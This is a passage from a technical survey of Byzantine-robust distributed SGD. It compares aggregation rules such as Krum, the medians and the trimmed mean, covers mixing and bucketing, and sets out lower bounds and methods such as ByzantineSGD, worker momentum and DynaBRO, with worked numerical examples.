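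In one dimension, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median, so it also returns 1. Krum returns 1 too, because a worker at 1 has 31 ones and 24 zeros among its 55 nearest neighbours and scores 24, while a worker at 0 scores 26. All three rules therefore have κ of at least 1.12 in the running example. The trimmed mean drops five zeros and five ones and returns 0.52.

Adding honest workers doesn't make Krum or either median order-optimal by this measure. An order-optimal rule needs a coefficient κ that shrinks in proportion to f/n, but Allouah and colleagues prove that κ is at least 1/3 for all three rules whenever there is a Byzantine worker, whatever n is. With one Byzantine worker in 1,000, the exact coefficient of the coordinate-wise median is 499/500, almost 1,000 times the lower bound. Krum's coefficient stays high because Krum returns one of the vectors it received, and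 that vector carries the full noise of one worker.

Karimireddy and colleagues made the same point in their 2021 paper with an example that has no attacker. Suppose each honest gradient is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true gradient is 0. With an odd number of workers, Krum and the median always return +1 or −1. With 60 workers, the median returns 0 only when the gradients split 30 to 30, which happens about 10% of the time. The median's expected squared error is then 0.90, compared with 0.017 for the plain average.

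In that example, the median is too high as often as it is too low, so its errors partly cancel over many rounds. Skewed noise is worse because the median's bias, discussed earlier, has the same sign in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues use the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. Its median is 1.26, so the server's estimate is 0.24 too low in every round, even with infinitely many honest workers. The trimmed mean is also biased, but less so, and its bias shrinks towards zero as the server trims less. The bias is 0.145 when the server drops one value in twelve at each end, and 0.013 when it drops one in a thousand.

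Their third example is closer to practice. Half of the training data belong to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Each worker computes its gradient from a single data point, and two gradients from the same class are much more alike than two from different classes. Krum and the medians then keep selecting a gradient from one of the two largest classes, so the model does not learn the others.

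Karimireddy and colleagues generalise these examples in a theorem showing that, on some simple convex problems with bounded variance, ordinary distributed SGD converges to the optimum while Krum and both medians do not. This holds for any number of workers, even when none is Byzantine. They advise caution with these rules when batches are small, which tends to produce several clusters of gradients, and when noise is heavy-tailed, as in language tasks. They expect the rules to suffice for standard image recognition with large batches, because the noise is then nearly Gaussian.

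κ is also of limited use for comparing rules when the noise is nearly Gaussian, because it describes a rule on its worst possible input, and Gaussian noise rarely produces anything like 29 zeros and 31 ones. With very many workers, in the same proportions as the running example, the worst attack moves the median by 0.114σ and the trimmed mean by 0.18σ. The median is therefore the better choice when the server can rely on Gaussian noise, although its κ is eleven times larger.

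### Shuffling and mixing the vectors first

Instead of replacing a weak rule, a server can reduce the honest spread before applying it.

Bucketing, described earlier as a step before filtering, can also be used before Krum or a median, a combination Karimireddy and colleagues analyse in their paper on heterogeneous data. Averaging vectors in groups of s reduces the expected squared distance between two clean group averages to 1/s of that between two honest vectors, but it can raise the corrupted fraction from δ to sδ.

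Their theorem sets s to the largest whole number that keeps sδ within the fraction the rule tolerates, which they put below 1/4 for Krum and below 1/2 for the medians. As δ shrinks, the groups grow in proportion to 1/δ, and the squared error falls to order δρ². For the coordinate-wise median, their bound has an extra factor of d. They suspected that this factor came from measuring noise by Euclidean length, and the coordinate-by-coordinate argument above shows that the factor is unnecessary.

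In the running example with s = 3, there are 20 groups. The five bad workers all land in different groups in 69% of shuffles, so a corrupted fraction of 1/4 is the typical case as well as the worst. The median of 20 values with five bad ones has κ = 1.5, and bucketing cuts the spread to a third. The product is 0.5, or about 0.6 after allowing for the honest vectors lost in groups that contain a bad worker, compared with 1.12 without bucketing. Bucketing worsens the guarantee for the trimmed mean. Dropping five averages at each end of 20 gives κ = 0.5, or 0.17 after multiplying by the reduced spread.

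These figures are averages over the random shuffle. Allouah and colleagues object that for any given shuffle there are inputs whose spread does not fall, for example when the members of each group hold identical vectors. An attacker can do the most damage in rounds with a bad shuffle.

Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, has no random step. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting itself, and then applies the rule. Finding the neighbours costs order dn², the same as Krum. If the rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

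8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

Each honest vector has at least n − 2f honest neighbours to average over, so the mixed versions of any two honest vectors end up close together. Byzantine vectors can enter these averages, but only if they are at least as close as the honest vectors they displace. The factor 8f/(n − f) limits the sum of the spread that remains among the honest workers' mixed vectors and the squared distance their centre has moved.

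With one bad worker in 1,000, that factor is 0.008, so mixing removes almost all the spread. In the running example the factor is 8/11 (about 0.73), so mixing hardly changes the guarantee. The table uses exact coefficients for the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, and published coefficients for the other two rules.

| Rule | 5 in 60, alone | 5 in 60, after mixing | 1 in 1,000, alone | 1 in 1,000, after mixing |
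|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.0010 | 0.0080 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.12 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| Geometric median | 4.84 | 4.25 | 4.0 | 0.040 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.056 |

With five bad workers out of 60, the mixing theorem lowers the figures for the geometric median and Krum only slightly, and with six it would raise them. It improves the figure for the coordinate-wise median only when there are three or fewer bad workers. With five, no rule can bring the guarantee below 0.73, because the formula gives that value even for κ = 0.

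The theorem probably understates how much mixing helps. In the example of 29 zeros and 31 ones, mixing turns each vector at 1 into 31/55, or 0.56, and each vector at 0 into 26/55, or 0.47, which is the honest average. The median of the mixed vectors is 0.56, and its squared error is 0.033 times the original spread, compared with 1.12 times without mixing. Allouah and colleagues report that mixing also helps the trimmed mean considerably in experiments, although their theory predicts no gain for it. They suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the difference.

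MultiKrum, the subject of the 2026 paper by Bareilles and colleagues, gets a similar benefit more simply. It averages the m vectors with the lowest Krum scores, so Krum is the case m = 1. Bareilles and colleagues cite work that tests only MultiKrum and does not mention Krum. With m = 55, MultiKrum returns 0.56 on the example above, but this choice of m can also let Byzantine vectors into the average. If there are 50 honest values at 0, five honest values at +a and five Byzantine values just inside −a, the Byzantine values score slightly better than the honest ones at +a. MultiKrum then keeps the Byzantine values and drops the honest ones at +a, and its squared error is 0.4 times the honest spread. With m = 50 it returns 0 on this input, and its squared error is 0.1 times the honest spread.

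### Guessing the number of Byzantine workers

Krum, the trimmed mean and mixing all take the number of Byzantine workers, f, as an input, but the server seldom knows it. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses a rule designed for f̂ Byzantine workers when there are actually f.

If f̂ is too low, the error can be unlimited. Suppose the server drops four values at each end, and five bad workers send 1,000,000. The server then averages the remaining 52 values, including one of the bad ones, which shifts the result by about 19,000. Chen and colleagues prove that for any f̂ below f, there is a rule that has a finite coefficient with f̂ bad workers but not with f. They also construct training problems on which such a rule makes the parameters diverge from any starting point and with any constant step size. The two medians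 avoid this problem. They do not use f̂, and both keep a finite coefficient with up to 29 bad workers out of 60.

If f̂ is too high, the floor rises. The proof repeats the argument with zeros and ones. Let f̂ workers send 1 and the rest send 0. A rule built for f̂ bad workers has to return 0, because the ones might all be Byzantine. But suppose that the ones are all honest and that the f Byzantine workers are among those sending 0. The honest average is then f̂/(n − f), and the ratio of squared error to spread is

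κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

The trimmed mean also attains this lower bound exactly. When the server drops f̂ values at each end, the result lies between two averages, each over at least n − f − f̂ honest values, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step is the same as before. Chen and colleagues prove attainability with a different rule, Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing, and their upper bound for it is 84 times the lower bound.

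The table gives the floor for 60 workers.

| Guess f̂ | No bad workers | 5 bad workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 29 | 0.94 | 1.12 |

Guarding against bad workers raises the floor more than the attack itself does. A server that guards against five bad workers has a floor of 0.091 when there are none and 0.10 when all five are present. The last row is the coordinate-wise median, which always guards against 29 bad workers, so its failures without an attacker are the result of a very cautious guess. Guessing one bad worker too many, such as 6 instead of 5, raises the floor by about a fifth, while guessing one too few can ruin the result.

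Chen and colleagues also tested this by training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset with 16 workers, four of which sent random noise. They used a trimmed mean with every guess from 0 to 7 for the number of such workers. When the workers held similar data, test accuracy was 26% for a guess of three, 76% for the correct guess of four and 74% for seven. When their data differed strongly, it was 11%, 55% and 44%. Random noise is a weak attack, so the drop at three does not show the worst case, but accuracy fell much more when the guess was too low than when it was too high, which fits the theory.

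### Lower bounds for the best rule and for the worst

Papers on aggregation use "lower bound" for two different statements. The bound κ ≥ f/(n − 2f) holds for every rule, while Shi and colleagues' bound, as noted earlier, limits only what can be guaranteed from a given κ. The difference can be large because rules with the same κ can behave very differently.

Two aggregation rules can have the same upper bound on their coefficient but very different typical errors, and a theorem that uses only that bound gives them the same guarantee. For example, suppose a server computes the trimmed mean of 60 numbers and adds 1.88 times the smallest standard deviation of any 55 of them. That smallest value is at most the standard deviation of the 55 honest numbers, whichever they are. The error is therefore at most 0.316 + 1.88 = 2.2 honest standard deviations, and the coefficient is at most 4.84, the published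 figure for the coordinate-wise median. If all 60 workers are honest and the noise is Gaussian, this rule misses the true gradient by about 1.5σ in the same direction every round, while the median typically misses by 0.16σ with a random sign.

The opponent in Shi and colleagues' proofs picks rules of this unhelpful kind. For one bound, they build two problems with different minima and a permitted rule that returns the same output on both. For another, they use a permitted rule that returns 0 while the workers' gradients are too noisy, so the parameters never leave their starting point. This shows that reaching a gradient of length ε takes at least on the order of κσ²/ε² samples per worker, even when all workers draw from the same data. Alistarh and colleagues' corresponding bound for the best rule is of order δ²σ²/ε².

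With κ = 0.1 and δ = 1/12, the two expressions differ by a factor of 14, ignoring constants. Part of the gap arises because Alistarh and colleagues assume bounded noise, while Shi and colleagues assume only bounded variance. With κ = 1.12, the exact value for the coordinate-wise median, the factor is about 160. A server using the median may need far fewer samples than this factor suggests, but proving it requires analysing the median itself under a stated class of noise.

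## From one average to a whole training run

Training estimates a gradient thousands of times, and each round starts from parameters that depend on all earlier estimates. Suppose that all workers draw examples from the same distribution, so that honest gradients differ only by batch noise. Suppose also that each honest worker sends one fresh gradient of variance σ² in each of T rounds.

Errors with random signs partly cancel over many rounds, but an attacker can push in the same direction every time. Dorfman and colleagues put the resulting bias at order σ√δ per round when only the variance is bounded, and SGD with a steady bias settles at some distance from the optimum. Larger batches reduce the noise that hides false gradients. But by Dorfman and colleagues' analysis, the batch has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, so each worker computes on the order of T² gradients, or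 100 million for 10,000 rounds. Whether fewer gradients are enough depends on whether the method keeps track of which worker sent which gradients.

### Methods that do not track workers

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a floor for permutation-invariant methods, which, as defined earlier, give the same output if someone reshuffles the workers' labels in every round. For any such method there is a μ-strongly convex problem with noise of variance σ² on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds the minimum by at least order

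δσ²/μ.

The number of rounds does not appear in this expression. The theorem covers Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean when the server applies them to raw gradients. The proof uses two one-dimensional problems.

1. In the first problem all 60 workers are honest, and the loss is μx²/2 − Gx, with its minimum at G/μ. A worker's gradient is μx − σ/√p with a small probability p, and μx otherwise. Choosing G = σ√p makes these gradients correct on average.
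2. In the second problem the loss is μx²/2, with its minimum at 0, and honest workers always send exactly μx.
3. In each round of the second problem, the Byzantine workers draw the number of large values that 60 workers would have sent in the first problem. That many of them send μx − σ/√p, and the others send μx.
4. As long as this number never exceeds f, the server receives the same vectors in both problems, apart from the labels.

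With p = δ/6, the two minima are σ√(δ/6)/μ apart, so no single answer is right for both problems. If f ≥ 4(1 + ln t), the attack works in all t rounds with probability at least one half, and the expected loss gap on the worse problem is at least δσ²/(96μ).

This condition is restrictive for small systems. It holds for only one round with five Byzantine workers, and for about 98,700 rounds with 50. It is this strict mostly because it relies on a loose bound on the tail of the binomial distribution. An exact calculation for 60 workers gives a chance of about 0.019% per round that more than five draw the large value, so the attack has an even chance of lasting 3,700 rounds. Making the large value rarer lets the attack last longer but lowers the floor. Reducing p from 1/72 to 1/600 gives the attack an even chance of lasting about 700 million rounds and lowers the floor by a factor of 8.

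The attack has a time limit only because a single round with six large values would expose it. With a different noise distribution, five Byzantine workers can hide permanently. Let each honest gradient be μx − s, where s is +1 with probability 0.544 in case 1 and 0.456 in case 2, and −1 otherwise. The mean of s is then +0.088 in case 1 and −0.088 in case 2, and its variance is just under 1 in both.

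1. In case 1, all five Byzantine workers report s = −1. The number of +1s among the 60 values is then the honest count, which averages 29.9.
2. In case 2, the honest count averages 25.1. The Byzantine workers look at it and add between zero and five +1s, so that the total follows exactly the distribution it has in case 1.

The second step is possible because the counts in the two cases, matched quantile by quantile, never differ by more than five. The server therefore receives the same distribution in both cases in every round, and the loss gap in the worse case is at least 0.0039σ²/μ however long training lasts. This bound is higher than the 0.0009σ²/μ from the general proof, but for small δ it is lower, because it scales with δ² and the theorem's bound scales with δ.

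A server that tracks each worker's reports across rounds would easily detect this. In case 1 the same five workers report −1 in every round, while an honest worker's average over 100 rounds is 0.088 ± 0.1.

If the attacker can pick new victims before every gradient, the labels carry no information and the floor applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues note that registering all participants in advance prevents workers from posing as somebody else or as several workers.

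### How many rounds any method needs

Tracking workers helps, but only up to a point. Alistarh and colleagues consider convex losses on a domain of radius D and ask for a point whose loss is within ε of the minimum, with probability at least 2/3. Every method needs at least order

D²σ²/(nε²) + δ²D²σ²/ε²

rounds. The first term is the known cost of SGD without Byzantine workers. For the second, the proof turns the training problem into one of telling two Gaussians apart.

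1. On the interval from −D to D, take the two losses εx/D and −εx/D. Their minima are at opposite ends, and a point within ε of the minimum has to be on the correct side of 0. A successful method therefore reveals the sign of the slope.
2. An honest gradient is the slope plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The slope is the same everywhere, so nothing the server does changes what it learns.
3. The rest follows the proof of Yin and colleagues, with T in place of m. A worker's T numbers form one draw from a T-dimensional Gaussian, and its two possible means are 2ε√T/D apart.
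4. The Byzantine workers can hide the difference if this distance is at most of order δσ. A successful method therefore needs T of order δ²D²σ²/ε² or more.

In this argument, the server receives each worker's entire history, so the bound covers methods that track workers. Solving for the error gives a lower bound of Dσ(1/√(nT) + δ/√T), which goes to zero as training continues, unlike the error floor for methods that ignore worker labels.

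With D = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the sampling-noise term in the running example is 167 rounds and the Byzantine term is 69, up to constants. The constants reverse that order on this problem. Sixty honest workers would need about 31 rounds to get the sign right two times in three. If five of the sixty are Byzantine, the exact Gaussian threshold from the one-dimensional case implies that no method can do better than a coin toss on the worse of the two losses in the first 130 rounds.

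As with a single average, adding workers while keeping the corrupted fraction fixed shrinks only the first term. The two terms are equal at 144 workers here.

| Workers | Sampling term | Corruption term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 5 bad | 167 | 69 | 236 |
| 144, 12 bad | 69 | 69 | 139 |
| 600, 50 bad | 17 | 69 | 86 |
| 6,000, 500 bad | 2 | 69 | 71 |

Going from 144 workers to 6,000 takes 42 times as many machines and saves about half the rounds.

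### ByzantineSGD

The obvious way to use a robust rule in training is to make each round's gradient accurate enough by itself. Each worker would average about 1/ε² gradients per round, over at least 1/ε rounds. For ε = 0.01, that is a million gradients per worker, while the lower bound is in the hundreds. ByzantineSGD, the method of Alistarh and colleagues, takes one gradient per worker per round and uses the totals across rounds to detect Byzantine workers. It assumes that every honest gradient is within V of the true one.

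The server keeps two running sums for each worker i:

- Bᵢ, the sum of all the gradients the worker has sent;
- Aᵢ, the sum of the inner products of each of those gradients with xₜ − x₁, the distance the parameters had moved when the worker sent it.

In every round the server does the following:

1. It takes the median of the A values. As a centre for the B vectors it picks any worker's B that has more than half of the others within a threshold, and it picks a centre for the current gradients in the same way.
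2. It permanently drops worker i if Aᵢ is more than 4DV√(TC) from its centre, if Bᵢ is more than 4V√(TC) from its centre, or if the current gradient is more than 4V from its centre. C is a logarithm, ln(16nT/ω), where ω is the allowed probability of failure.
3. It adds up the gradients of the remaining workers, divides by n, takes a step, and projects the result back onto the domain.

Over a whole run, a Byzantine worker raises the loss through the sum of ⟨lieₜ, xₜ − x*⟩, where lieₜ is the difference between the vector it sent and the true gradient, and x* is the optimum. The server can't compute this sum because it knows neither the true gradient nor x*, so it checks two sums instead. The A values track the sum of ⟨lieₜ, xₜ − x₁⟩, and the B vectors control the remainder, the sum of ⟨lieₜ, x₁ − x*⟩, because x₁ is at most D from x*. Honest workers' sums deviate from their true values by only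 about √T, so a worker that survives the checks can have contributed at most 16DV√(TC). Dividing the total for f such workers by nT gives 16δDV√(C/T), which matches the δ/√T dependence in the lower bound.

Byzantine workers can survive by keeping their errors small. In a run of 10,000 rounds with V = 1 and a 10% failure probability, the threshold for B is about 1,700. A worker that adds the same error of length 1 in every round reaches the threshold after about 1,700 rounds. A worker that keeps its error below 0.17 never reaches it, and five such workers shift the average by up to 0.014.

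The full guarantee for a smooth convex loss is of order

LD²/T + DV√C/√(nT) + δDV√C/√T.

The last two terms match the lower bound up to the logarithm, but the first does not. It is 100 rounds for L = D = 1 and ε = 0.01, and Alistarh and colleagues note that acceleration would reduce it to order √(LD²/ε), or 10 rounds. Even where the orders match, the constants leave a large gap. With all constants included, and L = D = V = 1, the theorem guarantees an error of 0.01 only after about 4.9 million rounds.

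ByzantineSGD uses every example once, while the median-based gradient descent of Yin and colleagues goes through all of each worker's data in every round.

### Worker momentum

Removing workers is a drastic step, and the proof for ByzantineSGD needs a convex loss and bounded noise. Karimireddy and colleagues leave the server's aggregation rule as it is and change what workers send. Honest worker i keeps a running average of its own gradients,

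mₜ = (1 − β)·gₜ + β·mₜ₋₁,

and sends mₜ in place of gₜ. With α = 1 − β, this averages roughly the last 1/α gradients. The noise in them is independent from round to round, so the variance of an honest message falls to about ασ²/2. A lie that points the same way in every round does not average out, and it ends up outside the spread of the honest messages.

The catch is that old gradients belong to old parameters. For ordinary SGD with momentum, their recursion for the squared error of m settles at about

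2ασ² + 4(Lη/α)²·‖m‖²,

where η is the step size. The first part is noise and the second is lag. Setting α = 8Lη keeps the lag at a sixteenth of the squared length of m, small enough for the progress of training to absorb, and then α can shrink together with the step size as T grows.

For smooth non-convex losses, and with a rule whose squared error is at most a constant times δρ², the average squared gradient norm over T rounds is at most of order

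σ√((1/n + δ)/T).

The δ term multiplies the number of training rounds by 1 + δn, which equals 1 + f. In the running example, training takes six times as many rounds as it would with 60 honest workers, ignoring constants. The noise need only have bounded variance.

For T = 10,000 and L = σ = 1, with an initial loss gap of 1 and a rule constant of 1, their formula gives a step size of 0.0066 and α = 0.053, so each message averages about 19 gradients. Without Byzantine workers, it would average about 10. In the example with s = ±1, an honest worker's momentum would vary around the true value of 0.088 with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and the five workers that always report −1 would be more than six standard deviations from that value.

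A point with a small gradient may also be a saddle point, from which the loss still falls in some direction. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents SafeguardSGD, which provably escapes saddle points and finds approximate local minima. Its sample and time complexity equal the best known for distributed SGD without Byzantine workers. Like ByzantineSGD, it filters workers by statistics accumulated over time, and it also needs bounded noise. Karimireddy and colleagues object to the filtering too, because permanently removing a worker is a high-risk decision, while clearing the list of suspects at the end of each window makes the result sensitive to the window's length. Their own momentum method is only guaranteed to reach points with a small gradient.

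### Memory when the attacker moves

Memory helps when the Byzantine set is fixed but becomes a weakness once the set can change, because a worker that has become honest still has its old false gradients in its running average. Dorfman and colleagues compare how much history each method uses. The last column gives the order of the window for T = 10,000, without constants.

| Method | Window | Rounds |
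|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | T | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | 316 |
| Worker momentum | √T | 100 |
| DynaBRO | log T | about 13 |

SafeguardSGD can handle a change in which workers are Byzantine if it falls exactly on the boundary between two windows, but an attacker can make the change at any time. Momentum has a different weakness. If five Byzantine workers are replaced by five new ones every 16 rounds, more than half of the 60 workers will have sent a false gradient at least once within a window of 100 rounds, so the server cannot rely on a majority that has been honest throughout. Dorfman and colleagues construct a similar attack that defeats worker momentum with only about √T changes over the run.

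Their own method, DynaBRO, collects the memory it needs inside a single round.

1. The server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each worker sends averages of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J fresh gradients, all at the current parameters.
3. The server applies a robust rule to each of the three groups and gets the vectors a₀, a₋ and a₊.
4. Its estimate is a₀ + 2^J·(a₊ − a₋), or just a₀ if 2^J exceeds T.

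The factor 2^J cancels the probability of drawing J, so on average the differences add up to the result of a batch of about T gradients. The bias is therefore the same as for that batch, of order σ√((κ + 1/n)/T). But each worker computes only about log₂T gradients on average, or about 13 when T = 10,000. The variance is larger by a factor of order log T.

Changes to the Byzantine set between rounds do no harm, since the estimate uses nothing from earlier rounds. This does not contradict the impossibility result, in which the set changes before every single gradient. Changes in the middle of a round matter because a₊ and a₋ may then be far apart, and the server would multiply the difference by 2^J. DynaBRO therefore falls back on a₀ if the difference is larger than honest noise allows. The earlier budget of about √T changes applies to these mid-round changes, and beyond it the error grows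 in proportion to their number.

An experiment on MNIST, with 17 workers of which 8 were Byzantine, is consistent with the idea of a window. The attackers flipped the signs of their gradients, and the server used a trimmed mean. Momentum with β = 0.99 (a window of 100) failed when the Byzantine set changed every 100 rounds, while β = 0.9 (a window of 10) still worked when it changed every 20. DynaBRO, without its check, was stable at every switching rate. But on CIFAR-10, momentum with β = 0.9 slightly outperformed DynaBRO in the configuration with the fewest Byzantine workers per round.

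The same problem arises even when the Byzantine workers stay the same, if the server samples only a few workers each round. If a server picks 5 of the 60 workers at random, Byzantine workers form a majority about once in 360 rounds, and no aggregation rule alone can protect training in such a round. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, handles this by clipping gradient differences. Each worker sends the change in its gradient since the last round. For an honest worker with an L-smooth loss, this change is at most L times the distance the parameters moved. The server can therefore clip every message at that scale, which limits the damage even a Byzantine majority can do in one round. The method belongs to a line of work on fixed, finite datasets, where workers can compute exact gradients from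 time to time. Dorfman and colleagues point out that this line of work gives no guarantee for the loss on new data.

### Why one rate has δ and the other √δ

The corruption term is δ/√T for ByzantineSGD and √(δ/T) for worker momentum. Part of the gap is a difference in units, since the ByzantineSGD bound is on the loss and the worker momentum bound is on the squared gradient norm. The power of δ differs because the two results make different assumptions about the noise, as in the estimate of a single average.

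The problem with two linear losses gives a larger lower bound when the noise is only assumed to have bounded variance. D = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01 as before, but an honest gradient is now +100 with probability 1/10,000 and 0 otherwise under one loss, and −100 with the same probability under the other. The mean is ±0.01 and the variance is just under 1. Over 953 rounds, one honest worker in eleven sees a non-zero gradient at least once, and the Byzantine workers can hide its sign by sending large values of the opposite sign, as before. So no method can reliably find the minimum within 953 rounds, compared with 130 for Gaussian noise. In general the bound is of order δD²σ²/ε² rounds, with δ in place of the δ² in the Gaussian bound. It doesn't apply to ByzantineSGD, because a cap V of a few σ rules out gradients of length 100.

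For convex losses, then, √δ is the correct dependence on δ when the server knows only the variance. Even if the noise is bounded, a method can still have √δ error because of its aggregation rule. Dorfman and colleagues note that a rule with coefficient κ cannot do better, since κ is at least of order δ and the error scales with √(κ/T).

They recover the dependence on δ with the median-filtered mean, a rule that has no finite κ. The server looks for a vector that has more than half of all vectors within τ/2 of it, then averages everything within τ of that vector. If there is no such vector, it returns zero. With τ set to a few times V/√N for averages of N gradients, no honest vector is excluded, and each surviving Byzantine vector moves the average by at most about τ/n. The squared error is then of order V²(δ² + 1/n)/N, up to logarithms, instead of V²(κ + 1/n)/N. Their convergence theorem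 has 32δ² where this argument suggests δ². Their theorem for ordinary rules has 2κ, so the proved advantage begins only when δ is below about 1/16. With 5 Byzantine workers in 60, the two guarantees are about equal.

### The query bounds of Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues count how many gradients each honest worker must compute before the gradient of the overall loss has length ε or less, when the opponent picks the worst rule with a given κ. (When workers hold different data, there is also an error that more computing cannot remove.) The bound is the sum of three terms. In the table, R is the distance from the starting point to the optimum and Δ is the initial loss gap. The figures for ε = 0.01 leave out constants and use κ = 0.1, which the trimmed mean attains in the running example, with σ = L = Δ = 1, μ = 0.01 and R = 100.

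| Source of the cost | Strongly convex | At ε = 0.01 | Non-convex | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the loss | √(L/μ)·ln(μR/ε) | 46 | LΔ/ε² | 10⁴ |
| Batch noise | σ²/((n − f)ε²) | 182 | LΔσ²/((n − f)ε⁴) | 1.8 × 10⁶ |
| The aggregation rule | κσ²/ε² | 1,000 | LΔκσ²/ε⁴ | 10⁷ |

For the first row, Shi and colleagues remove both the noise and the rule's error. All honest workers then send the same exact gradient, so the problem becomes the classical one of minimising a function on one machine. The non-convex bound uses a loss whose coordinates form a chain of length on the order of 1/ε². Each query reveals only the next coordinate, and the gradient norm stays above ε until the last one is known.

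The second row restores the gradient noise but keeps a perfect aggregation rule, so the n − f honest workers act like one machine with a batch size of n − f. On the chain, each noisy gradient reveals the next coordinate only with probability of order ε²/σ². Finding that coordinate therefore takes on the order of σ²/ε² queries in total, or σ²/((n − f)ε²) per honest worker.

The last row comes from the rule mentioned earlier that returns 0. Suppose the gradient at the starting point has length 2ε. If each worker sends an average of K gradients, the honest spread is about σ²/K. The output 0 is at squared distance 4ε² from the honest average, which the definition of κ allows as long as 4ε² ≤ κσ²/K. So the parameters may not move until K exceeds κσ²/(4ε²), which is 250 queries here. On the chain, a similar rule delays training at every coordinate.

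The last row does not contain n, because adding workers does not reduce the spread among them. It is κ(n − f) times the second row, a factor of 5.5 for the trimmed mean with five bad workers. For the coordinate-wise median, κ = 1.12 and the factor is about 61, which raises the last row to about 11,000 queries in the strongly convex case.

### Methods that reach the query bounds

The matching methods of Shi and colleagues work with any rule of coefficient κ. The basic one combines two standard tools, Nesterov's acceleration and variance reduction. Nesterov's acceleration evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current parameters, in the direction of the last step, which reduces the dependence in the first row from L/μ to √(L/μ). Variance reduction narrows the honest spread, and the error of a rule with coefficient κ is proportional to that spread. Momentum would narrow the spread only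 if β were close to 1. But acceleration requires β = (√(L/μ) − 1)/(√(L/μ) + 1), which is 0.82 for L/μ = 100, so the workers also use large batches.

With a fixed batch size, this method exceeds the strongly convex lower bound by a factor of ln(1/ε). The second method removes the logarithm by running the first in stages and doubling the batch size at each stage. Early stages start far from the optimum, so rough gradients are enough. Each stage takes the same number of steps (42 for L/μ = 100), so the last stage, with the largest batch, uses most of the samples.

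The upper and lower bounds match only if L/μ is treated as a constant. The upper bound multiplies the last two rows of the table by (L/μ)^(3/2), which is 1,000 in this example, and comes to about 1.2 million queries, while the lower bound is about 1,200. According to the comparison by Shi and colleagues, the older ByzantineSGD needs on the order of L/μ + (L/μ)(δ² + 1/n)σ²/ε² queries, or about 24,000 here, but it requires bounded noise and identical data. For strongly convex losses with a large L/μ, the number of queries required is therefore still unknown within a wide range.

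The upper and lower bounds match more closely in the non-convex case. Their third method repeatedly minimises f(z) + L‖z − z′‖², where f is the original loss and z′ is the result of the previous repetition. The added term makes each of these problems strongly convex, with a ratio of largest to smallest curvature of at most 3, so the factor that prevented a match in the previous case becomes a constant. About 32LΔ/ε² repetitions suffice. The total meets the non-convex bound except for a logarithm on the first row, and that row is the smallest of the three when ε is small.

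In practice, the gain over simple worker momentum is slight. Momentum matches the non-convex bound except for two extra terms, κσ⁴/((n − f)ε⁴) and σ²/((n − f)ε²). The first is 1/55 of the leading term in the running example and matters only when σ² exceeds about (n − f)LΔ. Shi and colleagues left the second and third methods out of their experiments because they are complicated to tune.

One earlier method seems to beat the non-convex bound. Karimireddy and colleagues also analyse momentum-based variance reduction, in which a worker evaluates its new examples at both the current and the previous parameters. It uses the difference to bring its running average up to date before it adds the new gradient, which removes most of the lag. The average squared gradient norm then falls as

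(Lσ√(δ + 1/n)/T)^(2/3),

so a gradient of length 0.01 takes on the order of 300,000 rounds in the running example, compared with 10 million for ordinary momentum. The lower bound of Shi and colleagues does not apply, because in their class of methods a worker draws a new example for every query and combines its gradients with non-negative weights only. Variance reduction of this kind reuses examples and subtracts old gradients. It also generally needs the gradient of every single example to change smoothly with the parameters, where the other results need this only for the average.

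## Accounting for workers with different data

Honest workers with different data send different gradients even without batch noise, so neither more rounds nor larger batches make their gradients agree. The goal is to minimise the honest workers' average loss, but the server does not know which workers are honest. This leaves an error floor that depends on G and B, the constants that bound how far honest gradients may differ.

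### Two honest groups with different optima

Suppose first that every honest worker sends the exact gradient of its own loss, with no batch noise. The model has one parameter x, and the 60 workers send gradients that fit these losses, where a is a fixed number:

| Workers | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | μx²/2 − ax |
| 6 to 55 | μx²/2 |
| 56 to 60 | μx²/2 + ax |

In case 1, workers 56 to 60 are Byzantine and have made up their loss. In case 2, workers 1 to 5 are Byzantine.

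1. The honest workers' average loss in case 1 is μx²/2 − ax/11, with its minimum at a/(11μ). In case 2 the minimum is at −a/(11μ).
2. In both cases and at every x, the mean squared deviation of the honest gradients is 10a²/121. With B = 0 it may be as large as G², so a can be 3.48G, and the two minima are at ±0.316G/μ.
3. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it returns the same x. The gradient of the honest loss there is μx − 0.316G in case 1 and μx + 0.316G in case 2, and at least one of these has a square of 0.1G² or more.

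The best answer is x = 0. For general n and f, the same construction gives a lower bound of f/(n − 2f) · G² on the squared gradient norm. Further rounds would not help, because they only repeat the same three groups. Raw data would not help either, because Byzantine workers can invent data that produce their loss.

Tracking workers over time exposes Byzantine workers when honest gradients differ only by batch noise. It does not help here because workers 1 to 5 deviate in the same direction in every round, even when they are honest.

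Karimireddy and colleagues used a slightly simpler pair of cases in their paper on heterogeneous data to prove a lower bound of order δG². In one case all 60 workers are honest, and five of them have the loss μx²/2 − (G/√δ)x. In the other, those five are Byzantine and the remaining 55 have identical losses. The minima are √δ·G/μ apart, so the squared gradient is at least δG²/4 in one of the cases, which is 0.021G² in the running example. The loss gap is δG²/(8μ), half the value printed in their proof.

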